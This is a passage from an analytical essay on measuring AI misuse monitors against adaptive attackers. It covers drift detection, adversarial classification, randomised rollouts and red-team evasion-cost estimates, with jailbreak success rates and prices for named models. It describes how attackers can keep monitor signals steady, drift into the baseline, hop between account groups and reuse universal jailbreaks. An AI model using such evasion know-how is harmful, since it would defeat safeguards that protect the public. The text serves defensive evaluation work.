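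Sandoval and Topcu point out that the detector can miss any change that doesn't alter its counts. This happened when they ran several campaigns one after another and, after each repair, added the latest kind of harm to the detector's definition of normal traffic. Two of the later campaigns never set off the alarm. A developer who keeps updating that definition can end up with a detector that treats attacks as normal. As in Leong's study, no attacker was responding to the defence. The campaigns were categories from an existing dataset that the researchers mixed in on a fixed schedule.

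### Hidden second models, and attackers who know about them

The problem of adaptive attackers is older than language models. An early label-free method, from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), tracked how many cases fell near a classifier's boundary, where it is least certain. This raised fewer false alarms than tracking all changes in the data. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) explained why the method could fail against an adversary. An attacker who can query the classifier and see its answers can learn what it accepts with confidence, and then avoid the uncertain region altogether.

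They divided the features between two models. One used half of them to make all the visible decisions, and the other was trained on the remaining half and kept hidden. An attacker could learn to imitate legitimate cases on the first half but got no feedback about the second. Successful attacks would then tend to pass the visible model but be flagged by the hidden one. When the two models disagreed more often, the system requested labels to check whether accuracy had fallen, and retrained only if it had. On simulated attacks in cybersecurity data, this needed labels for less than 6% of cases on average. The drawback is that the visible model uses only half of the features, which may make it easier to evade.

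Leong tested a similar idea with modern classifiers, with encouraging results against attackers who ignored the second model. The main classifier rated 49 attack prompts as safe, and comparing its ratings with those of a second classifier exposed 37 of them (75.5%). The best second classifier exposed 46. Adding random text of the same length to the same prompts caused a disagreement alarm only 12% of the time, so the alarms were not just a reaction to strange-looking input.

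The protection weakened when the attacker had full access to both models. Of 13 prompts that both models had initially rated as unsafe, the attacker got both to rate 6 as safe. Because the models agreed, comparing their ratings would not have revealed these attacks. Thirteen prompts are too few to give a reliable success rate, and most real attackers would have less access. But every signal in this section has the same weakness, because attackers who know what the developer is watching can often keep the signal steady. For example, they can stay close to ordinary traffic or change their methods slowly enough to become part of the baseline.

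Keeping the signal secret helps for a while, but attackers may infer it from what happens to them after an alarm. If a developer orders labels only after a label-free alarm, an attacker who suppresses the alarm also stops the labelling. If the developer instead spends part of the labelling budget on a random audit sample every day, whether or not anything looks unusual, attackers can't stop all the labelling by suppressing the alarm.

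## When detections fall, has misuse fallen or become harder to see?

Suppose a monitor catches 500 attacks a week, and audits put its detection rate at 80%. Attackers must then be making 625 attempts, of which 125 get through. A month later the monitor is catching only 250. If attempts have halved and the detection rate is still 80%, about 62 attacks a week get through. If attackers are still making 625 attempts, the rate has fallen to 40% and 375 get through. Harm has either halved or tripled, and the developer can't tell which from the count, because the equation

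detections = attempts × detection rate

has two unknowns.

Misuse can also fall while the remaining misuse becomes harder to detect. Suppose 500 of the original attempts were clumsy and the monitor caught 95% of them, while 125 were skilled and it caught 20%. If just over half of the clumsy attempts stop, detections again fall to 250. The detection rate drops from 80% to 69%, which looks like a failure, but successful attacks fall from 125 to about 112.

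Misuse that the monitor no longer detects may have stopped (deterrence), moved to another service or target (displacement), or continued in a form the monitor misses (evasion). The developer may also have changed the monitor, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier.

Detections sometimes fall because the defender can no longer see the traffic. NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of online child exploitation, counted 36.2 million incidents in 2023 and 29.2 million in 2024, according to the NZ Herald. Those figures already allow for a new practice of bundling related reports. Facebook accounted for the largest drop, and NCMEC told a US Senate committee that the "likeliest factor" was the end-to-end encryption Facebook began introducing in December 2023, which prevents the company from reading its users' messages. The fall is therefore not good evidence that abuse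 declined. In 2025 NCMEC received 21.3 million reports, a total that isn't directly comparable with the incident counts, while reports of online enticement rose by 158%.

### The spam filter that caught nothing

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary alters a harmful message whenever it gains more from getting past the classifier than it loses by making the change. In one of their experiments, a spammer gained 20 units for each message that reached a reader and lost 1 unit for each innocent word added to it, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

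The filter was naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from individual words. It caught 387 of 481 spam messages at first, but none of the 481 once the spammer added words to them. The spammer was still sending the same number of messages, but anyone watching only the number of detections would have concluded that spam had ended.

The researchers then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's response. For each message, it identifies the spam messages that a spammer would have disguised to look like this one, and adds their probability to the evidence for spam. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, the plain filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

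These results depend on the strong assumptions that the filter's designer and the spammer both know all the costs, and that the spammer knows the plain filter completely but believes nobody is anticipating the disguise. The new filter's 93 misses therefore came against a spammer who was still trying to beat the old one. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied attackers who have to learn about the classifier first.

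When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two values. The spammer added the words that looked most innocent, so those words became common in spam and the next filter stopped counting them as evidence of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, they became rare in spam again, and a later filter went back to counting them. A developer who tested the filter after a single round would have seen only one of the two values.

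### Setting the rules in public

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) asked how well a classifier can do if everyone knows how it works. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, then changes their own features if being accepted is worth more than the change costs. Jury aims to classify people correctly by their original features. Both players are assumed to know the cost of every change.

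Suppose a marketplace wants to admit sellers whose honest record earns at least 50 points. Fake reviews cost $1 a point, and admission is worth $20. If the published threshold is 50, any seller with 31 to 49 points will buy the difference. If the threshold is 69 instead, a seller with 50 points can still get in for $19, but a seller with 49 would have to spend the full $20 and has no reason to, so the marketplace admits all the sellers it wants and no others.

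The example also shows why the theory is hard to apply to misuse monitors. Honest sellers with 50 to 68 points have to buy fake reviews too, but in the model this is a success because they end up admitted. If a chatbot blocks a biology student's harmless question, the student will probably not study the classifier and rewrite the question. A margin added to catch attackers who adapt therefore produces false positives among harmless users.

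Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is the value of the final position minus the value of the starting one, or zero if that is negative. The marketplace has costs of this kind. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the requirement strong and somewhat unrealistic. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best classifier is intractable in the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a hardness result for finding even a locally optimal one.

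A rough estimate of the costs may be enough to be useful. On real review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when their cost estimates were substantially wrong and there was little gaming. However, they modelled the spammers' responses rather than observing them. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) removes the need to know the costs or people's true features in advance. It compares the defender's losses with those of the best fixed classifier in hindsight, accounting for how people would have responded to that classifier.

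### A stable monitor may not be the best one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, generalised these games. A prediction is performative if making it changes what happens. With θ for a model and *D*(θ) for the data that arise when that model is in use, the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on *D*(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would produce. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, which makes it look optimal.

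An invented example shows how the two can differ. A lenient monitor misses 50% of attacks and raises 100 false alarms a week, while a strict one misses 30% and raises 400. Each missed attack does as much harm as 10 false alarms. Attackers make 100 attempts a week against the lenient monitor but only 20 against the strict one, because many give up. The table gives the weekly harm, measured in false alarms.

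| Monitor being judged | On traffic under the lenient monitor (100 attempts) | On traffic under the strict monitor (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 600 | 200 |
| Strict | 700 | 460 |

The strict monitor is the better choice, with a loss of 460 on the traffic that results from deploying it, compared with 600 for the lenient monitor on its own traffic. But a developer who deploys the strict monitor will see few attacks and many false alarms in the recent data, and will calculate that loosening it would cut the loss to 200. After the change, attackers return and the loss rises to 600. The new data then favors keeping the lenient monitor, because the strict one would have a loss of 700 on the same traffic. The usual way of choosing a threshold, replaying recent traffic through each candidate, leads to this mistake.

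If attackers always respond as well as they can, the optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits first, and the stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing alone. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) makes this comparison. The developer in the example does better by committing to the strict monitor, even when tempted to loosen it.

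Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and a small change in the model produces only a small change in the data. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. Their theory requires no knowledge of attackers' costs, but it assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. Attackers who learn violate this assumption, since a monitor that deterred them in March may not deter them in June. The requirement that small model changes produce small data changes may also fail when many attackers face similar costs, because loosening the monitor slightly could make attacking worthwhile for all of them at once. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops this requirement by allowing a mixture of models, but a stable mixture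 can still perform poorly.

According to all these theories, a detection rate measured on fixed traffic only describes how a monitor performs against attackers who have not yet responded to it. A developer should evaluate the monitor together with the response it provokes, and minimise the harm that remains afterwards. The theories don't predict what that response will be, and Tax and colleagues say there is little insight into how fraudsters adapt, so a developer has to measure the response.

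### Looking for harm outside the monitor

The most direct evidence is a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the monitor. In the opening example, suppose victims report one in five successful attacks, or 25 a week. Reports will fall to about 12 if half of the attackers have given up, but rise to 75 if the attackers have learned to evade the monitor. The developer can use this comparison without knowing what share of attacks victims report, as long as that share hasn't changed. Auditing a sample of the traffic that the monitor passed can also distinguish the two cases. Planting attacks of a familiar kind may not, because the monitor might catch 80% of them in either case.

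A fall in harm on one service still leaves displacement as a possibility. The next table shows what each explanation predicts when detections fall.

| Explanation | Successful attacks on this service | Successful attacks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fall | No change |
| Displacement | Fall | Rise |
| Evasion | Rise | No change |

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines police action against websites that sell DDoS attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Police seized 49 web domains belonging to the largest of these services in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. The study used records from outside the affected services, combining logs of visits to the seized sites with tens of millions of attack records from academic and industry sources.

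Over half of the sites in the first wave returned under new addresses, within a median of one day, but they had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. Judged by visits alone, the operation would have looked very successful. But global attack volume fell by only 20% to 40%, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave had almost no visible effect on attacks. A few heavy users can launch many attacks, so visits and attacks need not fall by the same amount, but the gap suggests that many customers moved to other services.

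AI developers have much weaker signals of this kind. A person who stops asking one chatbot for help with malware may have given up or may be using a rival's model, and neither company can see both conversations. If the person has switched, the first company could count the drop in detections as a success even though the victims might be no better off.

### Introducing a monitor in stages

If a developer turns on a new monitor everywhere at once, they can only compare harm before and after, and can't separate the monitor's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Introducing the monitor region by region, in random order, lets them compare regions that have it with regions that don't yet at each stage. If harm drops in each region shortly after the monitor is introduced there, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

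Vu and colleagues describe an earlier natural experiment of this sort. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for DDoS services that such attacks were illegal. The advertisements appeared only in the UK and cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on UK targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, and the difference disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. That timing makes deterrence more plausible than a lasting trend in the UK. Similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed short-term results.

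The comparison assumes that, without the campaign, attacks on the UK would have risen as they did elsewhere. If some British users switched to foreign targets, the campaign contributed to the rise abroad, and the difference overstates how many attacks it prevented.

Staging also helps separate the attackers' response from the developer's own product changes. Tax and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem in fraud detection, but note that companies often try such changes on a fraction of users first. If only some users get a new payment page and the data shift only for them, the page is probably responsible.

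### Randomising across accounts, and how attackers spoil it

The cleanest comparison is usually a randomised trial, in which the developer randomly assigns half of all accounts to the new monitor and half to the old one, then measures harm in both groups with the same audits or victims' reports. Comparing detections would not work, because a monitor can produce more of them either by being better or by facing more attacks.

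A simple comparison of accounts under a new monitor with accounts under the old one assumes that there is no interference, which *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2024) defines as the treatment of one unit affecting the outcome of another. Attackers who move between the groups violate this assumption. Suppose each group would have 100 successful attacks a week under the old monitor. The new monitor stops 60 of the attacks in its group, but the attackers behind them open new accounts until they get one in the other group, where they succeed. The developer then counts 40 successful attacks in the new monitor's group and 160 in the other, and reports a 75% reduction. The total is still 200, so the new monitor has not reduced the number of successful attacks.

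The result also doesn't predict what will happen when every account gets the new monitor. With no old monitor to escape to, the 60 attackers might give up, leave for another service or look harder for a weakness. Interference can also hide a benefit. If rumours about the new monitor deter attackers in both groups, the groups will look alike even though harm has fallen. An attacker with accounts in both groups can also compare the responses and learn about the new monitor faster than if it had been switched on everywhere.

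One remedy is to randomise something harder to replace than an account, such as a payment card, a company or a whole country. This leaves fewer units to compare, so the estimate is less precise. Statistical methods that assume interference fades with distance, as it might between drivers in different parts of a city, are poorly suited to attackers who can open an account anywhere.

A developer can at least test for interference, which occurs when one user's treatment affects another user. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment, tried on LinkedIn, that produces more than one estimate of the same effect. Without interference, the estimates should agree, apart from chance. A developer could apply the idea by randomising some accounts individually and others in linked groups.

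*Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) uses the gradual rollouts that companies already carry out. In the example with 200 successful attacks, suppose the developer first gives the new monitor to 10% of accounts. Of the 20 attacks that would have succeeded there, 12 move to the remaining accounts, which then have 192 successful attacks instead of 180, a rise of 7%. At 50% coverage, the remaining accounts have 160 instead of 100, a rise of 60%. The monitor on these accounts hasn't changed, so if successful attacks per account increase as coverage widens, that points to displacement. Attacks might also be rising for other reasons, and using different levels of coverage in different countries at the same time would help to rule this out.

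None of these experiments justifies leaving a random group unprotected against catastrophic misuse. The developer can still compare two monitors that both meet the minimum standard, or two responses to a flag, such as refusing the request and switching to a weaker model.

### Should attackers know how the monitor works?

A developer might try to stop attackers from adapting to the monitor by hiding it from them. Hardt and colleagues argued that "Secrecy is not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier's rules from its decisions. They also valued transparency for its own sake where a classifier affects people's lives. But they allowed that analysis might show secrecy to be necessary for good performance on some problems.

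Secrecy can slow attackers' adaptation, which is why Facebook concealed its blocks from suspected phishing accounts. It gives a developer with few labels more time to measure the monitor before attackers change their methods. This advantage is temporary, and a detection rate measured while it lasts doesn't predict the monitor's performance after attackers discover what was hidden.

Anthropic tried invisible safeguards for requests about developing frontier AI models when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card as saying that these safeguards, unlike those for cybersecurity and biology, "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model itself. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers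 who lacked comparable safeguards.

Anthropic expected its covert limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. Its *System Card* (2026) records the change in an entry dated 11 June, and flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model. API users also receive a reason for the refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing national security among its reasons.

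*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which is a fair summary of the case for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target and very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that making the safeguard invisible had been "the wrong tradeoff" because users should know which safeguards apply to them and why. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

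The reversal came too soon to show whether the invisible version would have been harder to evade, and Anthropic published no measurements of that. Critics objected to the concealment and also to the restriction itself, which some said would concentrate advanced AI capabilities among too few people. Invisibility also makes the safeguard harder to validate, which Anthropic did not mention in its explanation. Someone who sees a refusal can complain, and complaints are one of the few quick sources of labels for false positives. A researcher who receives a weakened answer will probably blame the model or their own question, so the developer will receive few complaints even if the safeguard affects many harmless requests. This makes the claim of "very few false positives" harder to check.

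A monitor can't deter people who don't know it exists. In the example of the strict and lenient monitors, the strict one was better only because attackers knew about it and gave up. A developer can get much of this benefit by publishing which uses are prohibited and telling users when the monitor has acted, while keeping the thresholds and the selection of audit samples secret.

The National Crime Agency combined publicity and secrecy in a similar way against the DDoS services. It set up fake sites and announced in March 2023 that it had been doing so, to make customers distrust the whole market. Vu and colleagues found in underground discussions that users felt less safe and some operators had left the business, although there was no lasting fall in recorded attacks.

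## Can the effort of hired testers stand in for evidence from real attackers?

A developer guarding against catastrophic misuse may have no labelled attacks, no victims' reports and no group of users it could responsibly leave unprotected. It can still pay people to attack the monitor and record how hard they have to work. The developer then measures the monitor by its evasion cost, which is the time or money an attacker must spend to get past it, instead of by the share of attacks it catches.

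A monitor with a higher detection rate can still take less effort to evade. Suppose one monitor catches 99% of attempts and misses the rest at random. A program that makes 100 attempts an hour will get past it in about an hour. Another monitor catches only 95%, but all its misses come from one group using a technique that took 200 hours to find. The second monitor has the lower detection rate, but anyone without that technique would have to work far longer to get past it.

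Evasion cost has two advantages when attackers move fast. Labels arrive with almost no delay, as with planted attacks, although the developer still has to grade the answers. The result also depends less on last month's mix of attacks, because testers look for the weakest point. But the developer has to make assumptions about how testers compare with real attackers and how much effort real attackers will make before giving up.

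### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use the hours testers spend to estimate harm. The attacker in this example has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would need to ask. Testers then try to get the answers out of the protected assistant, and may reword the requests, split them up and take them in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The curve climbs slowly if the tester needs a new trick for every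 request. If the tester finds a universal jailbreak, it stays near zero and then rises steeply.

The developer measures account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the testers and make their results erratic. In the main test, the system tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second team works out the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for methods the team can't legally try. If replacing an account takes 5 hours and a tester would have triggered four bans, the developer adds 20 hours to that tester's curve. It then combines the curves into *E*(*r*), the distribution of the time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

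The next step is an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. For any situation,

expected harm per year = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*)*f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Let *p*₀ be that chance with no assistant, *p*₁ with an unprotected assistant and *p*₂ with a protected one. The uplift is the harm calculated with *p*₂ minus the harm calculated with *p*₀. (The paper prints the unprotected curve in its formula for harm with no assistant, which contradicts its own definitions and must be a slip.)

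Testers' hours enter through one equation:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*),

where *Q* is the number of requests a day that a novice would make if nothing stood in the way. An attacker who needs *r* answers would take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. With them, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but *E*(*r*) days later.

The following numbers are invented. Ten people a year make an attempt. Eight give up after 50 days and two after 150 days, and each would make two requests a day without safeguards. In the third row, evading the safeguards adds a day to every request, so each request takes three times as long. In the last row, the attacker needs 33 days to find a universal jailbreak, and the safeguards cause no delay after that.

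| | Chance of success in 50 days | Chance of success in 150 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.028 |
| Unprotected assistant | 5% | 20% | 0.80 |
| One extra day per request | 0.5% | 5% | 0.14 |
| Universal jailbreak after 33 days | 0.5% | 16% | 0.36 |

The last two rows are identical for people who give up after 50 days. But persistent attackers do almost as well with the universal jailbreak in the last row as they would with no safeguards, and the uplift is three times as large as in the third row (0.33 extra successes a year against 0.11). A developer who reported only the time to the first fulfilled request would rank the two rows in the wrong order, because the first success takes a day and a half in the third row and over a month in the last.

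### Where the uplift model is weakest

The testers determine only *E*(*r*). Experts have to supply *a*, *D*, *f* and *p*₀ from judgement, and *p*₁ from judgement and tests of the model's capabilities. A tenfold error in the number of attempts causes a tenfold error in the estimated harm, however long the testers work. The estimate of the safeguards' relative effect is more reliable. In the example, adding a day to each request cuts the uplift by 85% whatever the values of *a* and *D*, because both multiply every figure in the calculation.

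The model also assumes a fixed number of independent attempts. But a published bypass may attract people who would never have tried otherwise, and it removes most of the effort of evasion for all of them at once. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by giving testers whatever a novice could get, including public jailbreaks and a budget to buy private ones.

Two further assumptions are that time is the only thing the assistant changes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. The second is doubtful, because someone who meets resistance on one topic may well try a different route to the same end. Taken literally, the equation can also overstate how much safeguards help. If evasion takes long enough, *p*₂ falls below *p*₀, which would mean that attackers keep using the assistant even when they would do better without it. A developer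 should never let the estimate of *p*₂ fall below *p*₀.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false and call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that a developer can make each assumption cautious, but warn that too much caution would "cry wolf". They also say the argument is difficult to make for threats where a few answers could do serious damage. This limits the method because it works by multiplying a small delay over many requests.

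### What it means when nobody gets through

Testing often stops before every tester has succeeded, and the unsuccessful attempts are also evidence of the monitor's strength. Suppose two of five testers break a monitor, after 10 and 30 hours, and the other three stop without success after 20, 40 and 40 hours. The two successes took an average of 20 hours, but this figure understates the monitor's strength because it ignores the 100 hours the other testers spent without breaking it.

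Survival analysis, applied earlier to late fraud reports, can use the data from all five testers. One of the five succeeds after 10 hours, so an estimated 80% of testers would work past 10 hours without succeeding. After 30 hours, one of the three still working succeeds, and the estimate falls to 80% × 2/3 = 53%. If successes occur at a constant rate, that rate is estimated as 2 successes in 140 hours of testing, or one per 70 hours.

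Both calculations assume that testers who stop were as likely to succeed as those who carry on. A tester who gives up in frustration was probably less likely to succeed. A tester who has found a bypass and plans to sell it elsewhere looks the same in the records as one who failed.

If no tester breaks the monitor, the data give only an upper limit on the rate of breaks. At a constant rate of λ breaks an hour, the chance of seeing none in *H* hours is exp(−λ*H*), which is 5% when λ*H* is 3. After 3,000 hours without a break, the 95% upper limit is 3/3,000, or 1 break per 1,000 hours. If 20,000 members of the public then try for 10 hours each, that limit allows up to 200 breaks in their 200,000 hours. To be 95% confident that they would find none, the developer would need nearly 12 million tester-hours without a break.

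The constant rate is a strong assumption, because it makes 100 people working for 30 hours each equivalent to one person working for 3,000. If 100 testers find nothing in 30 hours each, a constant rate puts the upper limit on one attacker's chance of succeeding within 300 hours at 26%. That limit rises to 95% if people learn as they go and their success rate grows in proportion to the time they have already spent, because no tester worked past 30 hours.

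Matching the attackers' skill matters as much. Suppose only one person in 100 can break the monitor, and such a person needs 50 hours on average. A team of 30 testers who each work for 100 hours will find nothing 77% of the time, usually because none of them has the necessary talent. If 2,000 members of the public each work for 100 hours, about 17 will succeed.

### The testing of Anthropic's classifiers

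In 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which are monitors trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. Thousands of hours of red-teaming had given promising results. Cunningham and colleagues later retested a system of this first type along with three successors. They counted a break as "high-risk" if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all eight. An answer counted as detailed if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer.

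| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the first system. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, so a test that limited each tester to 30 hours would have missed it.

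Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such jailbreaks at about one per 580 hours. The trend in the table is encouraging but rests on few breaks. If the final system were as easy to break per attempt as the first, it would do this well about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the bounty and the questions along the way, and the systems guarded different models.

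Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result accurately reflected what its participants could do in the time they spent, but it did not predict what a more skilled group would do.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how FAR.AI arrived at the prices mentioned earlier. Its testers built attacks from 67 components, largely adapted from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced tester design another 500. They eliminated most of these with trials on a few requests, then tested each remaining combination on 72 requests in every field where it had passed. The five fields were chemical,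 biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one field.

| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average spending per random jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
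| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

The averages are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, the same calculation as one break per 70 hours. They depend heavily on what counts as finding a jailbreak. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who needs just one jailbreak and must confirm that it is reliable, after allowing for near-duplicates among the successes. An attacker who skipped the cheap trials would pay $954. The ranking of the models stays the same under all these changes, so it is more trustworthy than any of the prices. The announcement also exaggerates by describing the $58 attack as working across every domain, because the count includes attacks that work in only one, and none of them worked in biology.

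The lower limit of about $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same reasoning as the limit on breaks per hour, and is best read as a limit on the average cost. If the average were $14,200, an attacker with $1,000 would still have about a 7% chance of success. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with up to 0.3% of combinations working, or 300,000 out of 100 million.

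The automated grader adds another uncertainty. Checked against human labels, it missed 24% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes for every attack, even a perfect biological jailbreak would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. It must miss fewer for some attacks, because ten expert-designed attacks on the older Grok 4.3 cleared the bar in biology. Still, the absence of biological jailbreaks for all four models deserves less confidence than the other results.

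Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers. They left out adaptive attacks because of the expense, although they expect those to work better against the strongest models. Results on GPT-5.6 Sol support this expectation. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks, and AISI's testers had repeatedly broken its cyber safeguards before launch. The FAR.AI price covers only one way of searching for attacks, and an attacker can choose another.

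### Breaks per attempt and hours of expert time

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and holds public contests in attacking them, covers more recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker reports the chance that a single attempt to get help with a chemical or biological weapon succeeds.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
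| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of a chemical break after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. A program could easily make that many attempts. But a single break is a much smaller achievement than a universal jailbreak, and the attempts are probably not independent, since an attack that has just failed will often fail again.

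Gray Swan's contest of November 2026 provides rare data on how unequal attackers are. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and achieved 157,308 breaks, an average of 35 each. If skill, effort and choice of target had been equal, practically everyone would have had at least one break, but only 1,179 people (26%) did. The contest doesn't separate skill from persistence, but differences in either undermine a calculation that treats all hours as alike. The success rate per attempt was 2.8% overall, ranging from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest. An earlier contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI had 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The models and tasks were different, so the small drop between contests doesn't measure progress.

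AISI measures effort in expert time, which rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours in the example mentioned earlier. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, and the second required a new universal jailbreak, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Each figure is a single observation. If breaks occur at a constant rate, one success after 7 hours is compatible with an average time anywhere from 2 to about 280 hours. But two equally strong models would produce a gap this large only about 5% of the time.

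Davies calls the measure "pretty rough", and he put it at about 30 minutes to 5 hours, depending on the developer, for models current at the time. The newest comparable figure, AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5, is above that range, but it concerns cyber misuse, so it can't be combined with the biological series to show a trend. AISI found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Resistance seems to depend on the effort developers put into safeguards, so a tester's result for one model is a poor guide to its successor.

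### How testers differ from criminals

Hired testers are usually defended as being better at attacking than the people they imitate. This is plausible for the lone novice in Clymer and colleagues' example, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. It is much less plausible for a criminal group or a state, which can hire the same experts. A developer should therefore state which attackers its claim covers. Testers may also pose less of a challenge than their skill suggests if the developer has trained its monitor on their earlier attempts, because the monitor has then learned to resist their particular habits. Clymer and colleagues would keep testers' attempts out of the training data, except where the normal process for repairing weaknesses would have included them.

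The public has the advantage of numbers over hired testers, as the 200 possible breaks showed, and attackers can also reuse earlier attacks. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks on AI agents in Gray Swan's contests also worked on other models. Someone who breaks a weakly protected model may therefore already have part of an attack on a strongly protected one. The developer can also gather evidence easily this way, by trying every bypass reported for competitors' models on its own model.

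Differences in motive can distort the results in either direction. A tester who owns shares in the developer gains from a successful launch and may not look hard for problems, and a salaried tester may get bored. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with no such stake, pay contractors a bonus for results, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. Criminals risk arrest and can't be sure that a dangerous answer is correct, while testers don't face arrest and often receive a score straight away. Those two differences make the testers' task easier, so they bias the results toward overestimating the risk.

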